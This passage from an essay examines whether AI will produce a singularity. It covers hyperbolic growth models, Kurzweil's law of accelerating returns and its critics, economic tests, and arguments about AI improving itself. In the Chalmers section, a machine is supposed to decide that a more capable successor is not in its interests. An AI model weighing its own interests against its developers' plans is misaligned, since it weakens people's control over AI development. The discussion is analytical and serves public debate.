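The third phase depends on each round improving AI by a constant percentage. If each round instead added a constant amount, growth would become linear. The plateau comes when something else, such as limited hardware or training data, stops AI from improving.

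In this account, a super-exponential curve fits only part of the second phase. An observer in the middle of that phase could fit a hyperbola to the data and calculate when it would reach infinity, as von Foerster did. The date would be wrong, but progress would be speeding up. By the end of the third phase, AI might be many thousands of times as capable as before by some measure.

### When infinity comes from the measuring scale

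Some quantities can become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. Suppose an AI system does long jobs in hour-long steps, and one mistake ruins the job. Its time horizon is the length of job it completes half the time. Suppose also that developers raise the share of steps it gets right by one percentage point a month.

| Month | Steps the system gets right | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
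| 0 | 90% | 6.6 hours |
| 5 | 95% | 13.5 hours |
| 8 | 98% | 34 hours |
| 9 | 99% | 69 hours |
| 10 | 100% | Infinite |

The last column looks like a typical finite-time blow-up, and its figures follow a hyperbola almost exactly. The middle column describes the same progress, but shows a system that improves steadily and then stops making mistakes. After month 10 the system would be perfectly reliable at these jobs, but it might still be slow, expensive and unable to learn from experience.

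Ord compares such cases to what physicists call a coordinate singularity. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained an infinite quantity at the event horizon. Physicists took decades to establish that this infinity came from the coordinates he had used, whereas the singularity at the centre remains in any coordinates. The North Pole is a simpler example. It has no definite longitude because all lines of longitude meet there, but the ice is the same as it is a few metres away.

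Taking the logarithm of a measure can make exponential progress look linear, but if the measure goes to infinity in finite time, so does its logarithm, only more slowly. The infinity disappears only if the new scale has a maximum, as percentages do. Whether a blow-up in some measure of AI matters therefore depends on what a system with an infinite score could do.

### What a model that predicts infinity is good for

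A model can be useful even if its final prediction is impossible. In the hyperbolic example at the start, A reaches infinity after ten years. If the model failed a week before then, it would still have correctly described a more than 500-fold increase. The population formula also predicted the number of people in the 1990s quite well, more than 30 years after it was published.

The blow-up date is best read as the date by which the model must fail. A reader of the 1960 paper could have concluded that population growth would break with its historical pattern before about 2030, and would have been right. The equation could not show whether famine, war or smaller families would cause the break.

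Such models also imply that the main thing to watch for an intelligence explosion is the generation time, the time from one AI model to the next. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report it. A fall from a year to six months and then to three would be better evidence of a blow-up than a rising test score.

Using the equations to predict whether a blow-up will happen is harder. Jafari and colleagues propose estimating the exponent r from records such as power use and test scores, and treating a value above 1 as a warning. They also show that strict limits on resources such as electricity can rule out infinite growth, though AI could still improve dangerously fast within those limits. Ord objects to relying on such an estimate, because whether A blows up depends on its growth at every future level, which data from a limited period can't establish. The population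 data support his objection, since they fitted an exponent of almost exactly 2 when von Foerster and colleagues published their paper, but the growth rate began to fall within ten years.

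## The argument that technology and the economy are accelerating

Kurzweil makes the best-known case for a singularity in the sense of accelerating change. Unlike Good, who reasoned about what one future machine could do, Kurzweil relies on long records of past progress. Economists have looked for the same acceleration in output and productivity, with much less success.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

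Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, an essay that he later expanded into *The Singularity Is Near*, treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution. Combined with the book, his argument runs roughly like this:

1. People use each generation of technology to build the next, so progress feeds on itself.
2. Success also attracts money, so the growth rate itself rises.
3. Every method eventually reaches its limits, but a new one then takes over.
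4. So the computing power that a dollar buys will grow faster and faster, until machines far exceed all human brains together.
5. By then, people will understand the brain well enough to turn computing power into intelligence.
6. So a singularity will follow, in about 2045.

The main evidence is Kurzweil's graph of 49 calculators and computers from the whole twentieth century. It shows how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy on each machine, adjusted for inflation. Exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but his graph curved upwards. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. He calls this "double" exponential growth because the growth rate grows exponentially too.

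Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years, covers only the last part of the graph. Kurzweil counts it as the fifth method of computing, after electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. He expected that it would end by 2019 and that a sixth method would replace it.

Kurzweil then extends the pattern to technology as a whole, whose rate of progress he thinks doubles every decade. He estimates that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. A constant doubling time of ten years would give about 15,000 years, but his figure is higher because he thinks the doubling time is also shrinking.

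Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the singularity comes from his 2005 book, in which he estimated that a brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations a second. He expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations a second by the mid-2040s, as many as ten billion brains perform. He assumed the world would spend a trillion dollars a year on computing, which would buy a billion times as much. He expected people to merge with these machines, so that human intelligence would grow with them.

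Kurzweil rejects infinite growth, so his singularity is only the nearly vertical part of an exponential curve, which critics sometimes miss. He predicted that the world would make 20 years' worth of progress, at the rate of 2000, in the next 14 years, and as much again in the seven years after that. The historian Michael Bess objects in *Appendix L*, a supplement to one of his books, that such reasoning soon becomes absurd if taken literally. If each period were half as long as the last, infinitely many would fit in before 2028. But if the rate of progress doubles every decade, the periods last about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5, 3.4 and 2.8 years, and their total length grows without limit as more are added.

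### Objections to the law

Computer hardware has improved more slowly than Kurzweil's curve predicted. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu found in 2022 that the speed per dollar of graphics chips, which AI developers use most, had doubled about every two and a half years since 2006, while Kurzweil's graph implied a doubling time of less than one year. A defender could answer that better algorithms also count, and that the cost of a given mental ability has fallen much faster than the cost of computing. That is reasonable, but a law is hard to refute if its supporters can choose a new measure whenever the old one slows down.

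The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis argues that nothing in nature follows a pure exponential curve. Real growth usually follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off. Suppose one quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year, while another starts the same way but levels off at 1,000. After five years they stand at 32 and 31, so someone with only those years of data could not tell which was which. After ten years they stand at 1,024 and 506, and after fifteen at 32,768 and 970.

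The American historian Henry Adams made a similar extrapolation long before Kurzweil. According to Fisher and Severini, he started from the doubling rate of coal extraction, proposed a general "Law of Acceleration" in 1904, and later predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve. He argues that the curves form a cascade, each steeper than the one before, so that overall growth continues. This has happened several times in computing, but not in every field. Airliners went from about 160 kilometres an hour in the 1920s to about 900 by 1960, as jets replaced propellers. The supersonic Concorde should have been the next curve, but it stopped flying in 2003, and today's airliners are no faster than those of 1960.

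Even in computing, progress took more and more work. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) cites an economic study of Moore's law which found that the progress chipmakers got from a fixed amount of research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. They kept up the pace only by spending far more. This suggests that the trend depended partly on demand for faster chips and could end if people stopped paying for them.

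Kurzweil's other famous graph covers the history of life and civilisation. It plots milestones such as the first cells, the first humans and the printing press, with the time before the present on one axis and the time until the next milestone on the other. Both scales are logarithmic, and the points fall close to a straight line that leads to the present day. But almost any list that thins out with distance will do this. Suppose a historian picks one great event for each tenfold span of time:

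| Years ago | Years until the next event |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 900,000 |
| 100,000 | 90,000 |
| 10,000 | 9,000 |
| 1,000 | 900 |
| 100 | 90 |

These points lie exactly on a straight line, and change seems to get ten times faster at each step. But the writer Kevin Kelly pointed out in 2006 that such a chart always puts the singularity at about the date when someone draws it. A monk in the year 1000 who picked events in the same way would have got the same line, ending in his own time.

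Kurzweil responds to the charge that he picked milestones to suit his theory by saying that he took them from 15 independent lists, including one from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. This answers the charge, but all the lists share a bias towards the recent past, because people everywhere remember more of it. Modis, who compiled one of the lists, also objected that deciding what counts as a milestone is a matter of judgement.

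In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that faster computers won't lead to machine intelligence without the right software, and that writing it would require a scientific understanding of how the mind works. They said the timing of such insights can't be predicted. They also described a "complexity brake", in which progress slows as scientists learn more about a natural system such as the brain, because they keep finding more detail.

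Kurzweil replied that the brain's design can't be as complicated as it looks, because the genome that specifies it contains only about 50 million bytes of information, not counting repetition. He also compared his law to thermodynamics, which physicists can use to predict reliably how a gas behaves even though they can't predict what a single molecule will do. The comparison is weak, because physicists can explain why the average behaviour of molecules is stable, but nobody has a comparable explanation for inventions.

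Later developments count against both sides. Language models learned to write text and prove theorems without anyone working out how the brain does it, which counts against Allen and Greaves. But Kurzweil also expected progress to come mainly from studying the brain, and the new systems depended on insights that no hardware trend predicted, such as the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017.

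### What current AI trends show

The best evidence for acceleration now comes from AI. METR gives AI models tasks that skilled people have also attempted, and estimates each model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. In METR's original data, from 2019 to 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months (METR, 2026). METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which means growth of about tenfold a year instead of just over threefold. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and is now up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

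The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, an independent reanalysis, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but the horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. Estimates for long tasks are the least certain. In January, METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) cites an estimate METR made in the spring, which put one model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours.

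The price of AI has changed even faster. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games at different dates. The cost fell by 47 per cent a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, scoring 75 per cent on a set of PhD-level science questions cost 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

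They also compare this rate with those of earlier technologies. Translated into halving times, their ratios come out roughly as follows:

| Technology | Time for the price to halve |
|---|---|
| AI at a given test score | 3 months |
| DNA sequencing | 13 months |
| Computing | 20 months |
| Lithium batteries | 5 years |
| Electricity, in the century to 1973 | 15 years |

Progress can be fast without accelerating. A price that falls 13-fold every year is falling exponentially at a constant rate. The price of achieving any particular score falls by 66 per cent a quarter at first, but by only 32 per cent a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. In a comment on their article, Nils Lehr added that investors may be subsidising prices, since AI companies sell at a loss.

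METR's figures are better evidence of acceleration, because the doubling time has shortened. But one change of pace doesn't show that another will follow, and the speed-up may apply only to some kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. METR's own results also suggest that the speed-up may be limited in this way. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI tests, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

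A long time horizon on test problems does not guarantee an equally long one on ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) extrapolated from benchmarks to estimate that the best models should complete 27-hour tasks 80 per cent of the time. His comparison with records of real use implies that, at the same success rate, they can complete tasks of about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. Part of this gap may exist because staff give the models vague or impossible tasks, as Naam discusses. The gap is also much narrower at METR's usual standard of a 50 per cent success rate. OpenAI reported that in October its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. AI is therefore less capable at real work than the tests suggest, but it is improving quickly.

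It is also unclear how much a doubling of the time horizon matters in practice. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that a small gain on a test could reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse. Going from one-day to two-day tasks might change little in an office, while going from two-month to four-month tasks might let an agent run a whole research project.

### Growth modes in economic history

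If technology is transforming the world faster and faster, output should eventually grow faster too. Soon after Kurzweil's book came out, Econlib (2005), an economics website, proposed testing this by whether output per person in 2025 was more than five times as high as in 2005. That would have required growth of more than 8 per cent a year. In the United States, output per person rose by only about 30 per cent over those 20 years.

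The longer record looks better for Kurzweil's side, but only until 1975. According to the essay *Hyperbolic growth*, successive doublings of world output since the year 0 took 1,000 years, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. The last of these ended in 1975. The next doubling took 20 years and the one after that even longer, so output growth stopped accelerating at about the same time as population growth did.

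The economist Robin Hanson doubts that this history follows one smooth curve. Hanson (1998), in *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, fits it with three periods of steady exponential growth, with fairly sudden changes between them:

| Growth mode | Approximate doubling time of the world economy |
|---|---|
| Hunting | 250,000 years |
| Farming | 1,000 years |
| Industry | 15 years |

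Hanson then estimates when a fourth mode might begin and how fast the economy would grow in it. Within each earlier mode, the economy grew by a factor of a few hundred, or about eight doublings. The industrial economy doubles every 15 years, so eight doublings take 120 years, and this mode may be near its end. The last two jumps in speed were by factors of about 250 and 60. If the next were as large, the economy would double every three weeks to three months. An early message, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998), gave a wider range of doubling times, from one month to four years.

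Three modes provide only two transitions, which is very little to generalise from, and Hanson says the pattern only "weakly suggests" a new mode. The pattern also does not explain what would cause one. It is most useful as a reply to people who dismiss much faster growth as unthinkable. A farmer in 1700 whose economy had always taken centuries to double would have found a doubling every 15 years just as hard to believe. Hanson's account also makes the slowdown since 1975 less damaging to the argument, because he expects growth within a mode to be steady rather than accelerating.

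### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

William Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, worked out what the economy should look like as a singularity approaches. He uses "singularity" to mean a sharp, continuing rise in economic growth, so his singularity would be a version of accelerating change.

Nordhaus's argument depends chiefly on how easily information technology can replace other inputs, such as labour. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, firms buy so much more computing as its price falls that its share of their spending rises. If it is below 1, a rising share goes to the scarce input, which limits output.

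*Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, describes one of Nordhaus's simulations. The number of workers stays constant, the elasticity is 1.25, and capital gets 10 per cent more productive every year. Growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes, because machines gradually take over nearly all production. Output then depends on how many machines there are and how productive each one is. If their owners reinvest a fixed share of output, the stock of machines grows by a higher percentage each year. Output then grows faster than exponentially, but there is no date on which it would reach infinity.

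Nordhaus derived six predictions from his model and compared them with economic data. In four cases, the data moved in the opposite direction. Productivity growth, for example, should have been rising but was falling. The model also predicts that the share of income going to the owners of capital should approach 100 per cent. According to a forum post, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, Nordhaus concluded that no singularity is near, meaning none before 2100.

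These tests are good evidence that an economic singularity had not begun when he ran them, but weaker evidence about the next few decades, because his data come from before today's language models and growth in his own simulation rises only slowly at first. Official figures since then are a little more favourable to the argument for acceleration. US output per hour grew by about 2 to 3 per cent a year in 2024 and 2025, compared with about 1.5 per cent a year from 2007 to 2019. But it grew at least as fast in the decade after 1995, when businesses were adopting the internet, before slowing again.

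Other economists doubt that technology has been growing even exponentially, let alone faster. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) found that total factor productivity, the output a country gets from a given amount of labour and capital, rises by roughly equal amounts each year, not equal percentages. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, it grows by 2 per cent at first but by only 1 per cent once it reaches 200.

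This is almost the reverse of Kurzweil's law, though it allows for sudden changes. Philippon (2023) found in *Additive Growth* that the yearly gains became larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930. AI could bring another such increase, but gains that were larger and still constant from year to year would be far from a singularity.

### Bottlenecks in the wider economy

One explanation for the modest effect of spectacular inventions on growth is that most goods need many kinds of work. Suppose a product takes 100 hours of work, and AI makes half of it instant. The other 50 hours remain, so the same workforce can make only twice as much, however good the AI is at its half. This doubling already assumes that the freed workers move to the remaining tasks.

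The general rule, where p is the share of the work that AI speeds up and s is how many times faster it does that share, is

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | If AI does it 10 times as fast | If AI does it instantly |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |
| 100% | 10 times | No limit |

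Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built a model of economic growth on this idea in 2017. They argued that growth depends less on what an economy does well than on tasks that are essential but hard to improve. Tractors and fertiliser, for example, made farmers far more productive, but people can only eat so much, so food became cheap and farming shrank to a small part of rich economies. Most spending moved to areas such as health care and education, where productivity rises slowly. In their model, machines can take over more and more tasks for centuries while growth stays at an ordinary rate.

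The same model can also produce a singularity. If machines can do every task, including research, no bottleneck is left, and in some versions output reaches infinity in finite time. The table shows how much the last few tasks matter. If AI does its share of the work instantly, raising that share from 50 to 90 per cent makes production five times as fast, and raising it from 90 to 99 per cent makes it another ten times as fast. Slow growth while AI does half of all work would therefore be weak evidence of what happens when it does nearly everything.

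The disagreement is then about which tasks will stay slow. Physical work is an obvious candidate, but a superintelligence might design good robots. Some tasks, such as a jury's discussion or a concert by human musicians, may stay slow because people want them to. These would limit growth only if people refused to accept substitutes. If everything except concerts became a thousand times more productive, the economy would be transformed, though its official growth rate might look ordinary.

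### Whether adoption sets the pace

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity and the internet did. They distinguish the invention of new AI methods from the development of useful products and from adoption by people and organisations. Invention may be very fast, but adoption depends on how quickly people can change their habits, firms reorganise and regulators confirm that a product is safe.

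Factory owners could buy electric motors in the 1880s, but productivity did not rise much until the 1920s. At first, owners replaced a central steam engine with one big electric motor. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work, which required new buildings and newly trained staff. A hospital that buys an excellent diagnostic model may likewise gain little until appointments, insurance rules and legal responsibilities change.

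Narayanan and Kapoor also think that tests make AI look more useful than it is, because the easiest abilities to measure are rarely the ones that limit what a profession can do. A model that passes the bar exam still can't do most of a lawyer's job. Newsroom America reports that Kapoor was not surprised by METR's finding that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

Critics of the comparison with electricity point out that AI reaches customers through computers and phones they already own, and that ChatGPT took only about two months to reach an estimated 100 million users. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that using a chatbot now and then is not the same as rebuilding a business around it. A better objection is that AI, unlike an electric motor, could do much of the rebuilding itself. A capable agent could rewrite a firm's software and teach its staff. That would shorten the delays caused by a lack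 of skill, but not those caused by law or mistrust.

Members of the AI Futures Project also objected in 2025 that a company can use AI to build better AI without waiting for the rest of the economy. A developer could have a superintelligence before hospitals have settled who is liable for a chatbot's mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such a system would gain much power while people controlled where it could act, and they expect slow experiments and scarce data to hold back research itself.

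Later that year, the two camps published a list of points on which they agreed, including that AI would remain a normal technology until developers built "strong AGI" and that the world would not be normal after that. They disagreed mainly about how soon that could happen, and neither the history of electric motors nor the record of economic growth can settle the question.

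## The argument that AI will improve itself

Even if AI changes the wider economy slowly, it could still cause an intelligence explosion inside the companies that develop it. Whether it does depends on how much each improvement in AI helps produce the next.

### From Good to Chalmers

Good's argument of 1965 is short:

1. An ultraintelligent machine would far surpass people at every intellectual activity.
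2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the machine could design better machines than people can, including one better than itself, and an intelligence explosion would follow.

A machine that is a better designer than the people who built it should be able to build something better than they did, but this doesn't show that large improvements will continue. The next machine might be only slightly better, and the one after that hardly better at all.

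Chalmers tried to close this gap with what he calls the amplification premise. Suppose that machines have already reached the human level and passed it. The argument then continues:

1. Call the first machine that is more intelligent than any human AI₁, and note by what margin it exceeds its creator.
2. Each machine in the series can create another that exceeds it by at least the same margin.
3. Unless something stops them, AI₁ therefore creates AI₂, AI₂ creates AI₃, and so on.
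4. Enough steps of this size add up to superintelligence.

If the margin is 10 per cent, and superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence, 49 generations are enough.

The second step depends on the proportionality thesis, the assumption that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis only needs to hold for one type of machine that people can build, and for long enough to reach superintelligence. The series could start with a system that is less intelligent than people overall but good enough at improving itself.

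Chalmers also gave an example of how the thesis could fail. A 10 per cent gain in intelligence might lead to a gain of only 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The table compares this with steady gains, starting from an intelligence of 1.

| Generation | Every gain is 10% | Each gain is half the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.16 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.18 |
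| 5 | 1.61 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.21 |
| 50 | 117 | 1.21 |

In the last column, every machine builds a better one, just as Good expected, but the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent. If the gains shrank more slowly, the total might have no limit but still grow very gradually. With gains of 10 per cent, 5 per cent, 3.3 per cent, 2.5 per cent and so on, intelligence would take about 620 generations to double.

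Chalmers thinks the proportionality thesis is plausible. He points out that Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, but Turing could invent a computer and the average person could invent nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer, so intelligence and design ability are not the same. These are good objections, and the example shows at most that the thesis was true once, which sceptics don't deny.

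### An explosion in a single ability

Chalmers's version of the argument for specific abilities, such as programming, works for any ability G that meets two conditions:

- People can create a system with more G than they have themselves.
- If one system has more G than another, the best successor it can build has more G too, by at least the same ratio.

If the first machine has 1.1 times as much G as its makers, the second can have at least 1.1² times as much, the third 1.1³ times, and so on. Chalmers calls an ability like G self-amplifying.

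Skill at AI research is now the obvious candidate for an ability that could amplify itself. That is easier to believe of this one skill than of every mental ability, and companies can partly measure the skill. As with programming, though, other abilities would improve only if they were linked to AI research skill.

Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion was motivation, because people or machines able to continue it might choose not to. People might decide not to build the next system, or a machine might decide that a more intelligent successor was not in its interests. The delays that Anthropic and OpenAI imposed on themselves in 2026 are small examples of people holding back.

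### Bostrom's 18-month model

Bostrom replaced the series of machines with a continuous process. In his 2014 book, the speed at which a system's intelligence grows depends on two quantities:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort put into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how much effort it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one more unit. Once an AI can contribute to its own design, optimisation power rises as the AI improves. If optimisation power rises in proportion to the AI's intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, the AI's intelligence grows exponentially.

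Bostrom's most dramatic example also assumes that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that a system twice as intelligent takes half as much effort to improve by a further unit. At first, the system doubles in ability every 18 months under constant human effort. Eventually it contributes as much to the work as all its human designers together, and its contribution keeps growing with its intelligence. The next doubling takes only 7.5 months. The system is a thousand times as capable 17.9 months after it matches its designers' contribution, and at 18 months the equation gives infinity.

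Bostrom based the 18-month doubling roughly on Moore's law and improvements in software. Thorstad objects that chipmakers did not achieve this progress with constant effort. The economic study *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom and colleagues, 2020) measured an eighteen-fold increase in the research they needed. Thorstad adds that doubling the number of transistors doesn't double intelligence, so the historical record gives little support to either of Bostrom's assumptions.

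### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

Thorstad's wider target is the claim that AI will improve at an accelerating rate until it is hundreds or thousands of times as intelligent as people. He gives five reasons to doubt it:

1. Such growth would be extraordinary, so it needs unusually strong evidence.
2. Good ideas get harder to find. Research is like fishing in a pond where the easiest fish go first. In the 1950s, US regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research. By the 2000s they approved fewer than one.
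3. A single bottleneck can hold up a whole process. Better chips, for example, require new factories and a lot of energy, however quickly someone designs them.
4. Physical limits get in the way. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing in more of them makes chips overheat.
5. Intelligence rises more slowly than computing power. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. Exponential growth in computing brought only steady, linear gains in chess, Go, weather forecasting and the prediction of protein shapes.

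The fifth reason depends on the choice of scale, since linear growth in chess ratings means exponential growth in the odds of winning. The fourth shows that growth must end, but it could end far above the human level. The first is fair, but it is weaker against the claim that there will be a smaller explosion. Thorstad accepts that falling research productivity may do little to stop AI from going somewhat beyond what people know now.

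Research productivity is the amount of progress obtained from a fixed amount of research effort. Thorstad argues that it will keep falling even if AI replaces human researchers, because the problems themselves get harder. Defenders of the intelligence explosion can accept this and reply that improving AI also increases the number of AI systems that can do research. If a company makes its models twice as efficient, it can run twice as many of them on the same computers. The dispute is then about whether the number of researchers rises quickly enough to make up for the harder problems.

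### The dispute in one equation

An equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 puts both effects together:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant for how productive each one is. The other two numbers measure the obstacles:

- λ, which is at most 1, shows how well researchers work side by side. They sometimes duplicate one another's work. If λ is 0.5, it takes four times as many of them to double the speed of progress.
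- β shows how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, then once A has quadrupled, the same researchers achieve only half the percentage growth.

If the number of researchers stays the same and β is above zero, percentage growth gradually slows down. This is Thorstad's second reason.

Ord explains how recent studies adapt the equation to AI. Let A be the efficiency of AI, meaning how much research work it does with a given amount of computing, and let C be the amount of computing that a company devotes to research. If AI does all the work, the number of researchers is L = CA. Substituting this into the equation gives

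dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, δC^λ A^(λ−β). With a fixed amount of computing, this rate rises with A only if λ is greater than β. If the two are equal, growth is exponential, and if β is greater, growth slows. The table shows how the growth rate changes as AI becomes more efficient.

| λ | β | Growth rate once A is 10 times as high | Growth rate once A is 1,000 times as high |
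|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 2 times the original | 8 times the original |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | Half the original | An eighth of the original |

In the first row, growth would reach infinity in finite time if the equation held forever. Ord points out that the equation describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, in which the researchers become more numerous but not smarter. He therefore treats it as something like a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

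Moore's law provides a way to estimate the two numbers. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, increasing about three-million-fold in total. The amount of research needed to sustain that growth rate rose 18-fold. The equation then gives 18^λ = 3,000,000^β, so λ is about five times β.

The eighteen-fold fall in the productivity of chip research is weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion than it seems, because if the number of chip researchers had grown as fast as the power of their chips, progress would have accelerated enormously. An OECD analysis also notes that many researchers don't accept the study's framing, in which a constant number of researchers should be able to produce exponential progress. But transistor counts are a poor measure of what AI can do, and chipmakers needed expensive factories as well as researchers.

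Other estimates are less favourable. Bloom's team found that β was about three times λ for the US economy as a whole, which rules out acceleration. In 2024, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho studied several kinds of software and estimated that λ was about 0.8 times β for the chess program Stockfish but larger than β in some other fields. For AI software, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden guessed in 2025 that the ratio of λ to β was about 1.2, with a plausible range from 0.4 to 3.6. Growth accelerates only if this ratio is above 1, so published estimates don't settle whether it would accelerate, even if AI did all the research and computing were never a bottleneck.

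### Whether computing power would run out

AI researchers also need computers for their experiments. A thousand brilliant agents sharing one small computer would spend most of their time waiting to use it. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tried to measure how far extra thinking can make up for a shortage of computing power.

As in Nordhaus's work on the economy, the answer depends on an elasticity of substitution, in this case between research staff and computing. If it is above 1, clever researchers can get by with fewer or smaller experiments, and an explosion is possible whenever λ exceeds β. If it is below 1, a fixed amount of computing limits useful research effort, no matter how many agents a company runs. Growth could then accelerate only if ideas got easier to find as research advanced. Whitfill and Wu think this is implausible,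 because human researchers alone would then be enough to cause an explosion.

They estimated the elasticity from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how the amount of computing per employee changed as computing got cheaper compared with wages, and analysed the data in two ways:

| What counts as the second input, besides staff | Estimated elasticity | Meaning |
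|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 2.58 | Staff can largely replace computing |
| Experiments close to the size of the largest models | −0.10 (in effect zero) | Staff can't replace experiments |

The results conflict because the price of computing fell while the price of a large experiment rose. If computing becomes ten times cheaper but the largest models need a hundred times as much of it, each experiment at that scale costs ten times as much. In both analyses, the companies spent a growing share of their money on computing. In the first, they were buying much more of something that had become cheap, which suggests computing can replace staff. In the second, they kept paying for something that had become expensive, which suggests they couldn't do without it.

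Whitfill and Wu don't know which analysis is right. The first uses better data, but the second is more realistic if discoveries on small models often fail on large ones. For the second, they had no figures for how much computing each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training. That assumption practically fixes the number of large experiments in advance, and they warn that the result could be badly wrong.

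The data also end before AI agents did much research. If AI got better at using small experiments to predict how large models behave, the same computers would support more useful research. Computing power might therefore limit progress less as AI improved, though nobody has measured how much less.

### Evidence from inside the companies

A year ago, sceptics could still argue that nothing like self-improvement was happening. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) wrote that systems built to improve themselves made modest gains for a cycle or two and then stalled, and that people had made every major breakthrough. One of the best examples of self-improvement at the time was AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that found ways to cut language models' training time by 1 per cent. Halving it would take about 70 improvements of that size.

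El Louadi also argued that spending on AI research had risen almost fivefold since 2020, while yearly gains on a popular test of knowledge had shrunk from 16.1 points to 3.6. The smaller gains are weak evidence of diminishing returns, because the best models were already close to a perfect score. The claim that AI contributes little to AI research is out of date.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives the most detailed published figures. It reports that the company's research department was using 3.1 working days of agent time for every working day of human time. OpenAI considered that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that take a skilled person a few days. Researchers were running more experiments than ever, though they also had more computing power for them.

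The November report from OpenAI, which found that agents' unaided success at two-to-four-hour research tasks had doubled, also covers longer tasks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures:

| Task | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied with the type of work. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

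The improvement is large, but it covers only the tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, so some of it could come from staff learning which jobs agents do well. People at OpenAI still choose the research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and agents did very little high-level planning. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main bottleneck. Thomas Kwa, who works at METR, similarly argues that however fast programming gets, the rest of a researcher's work still takes time.

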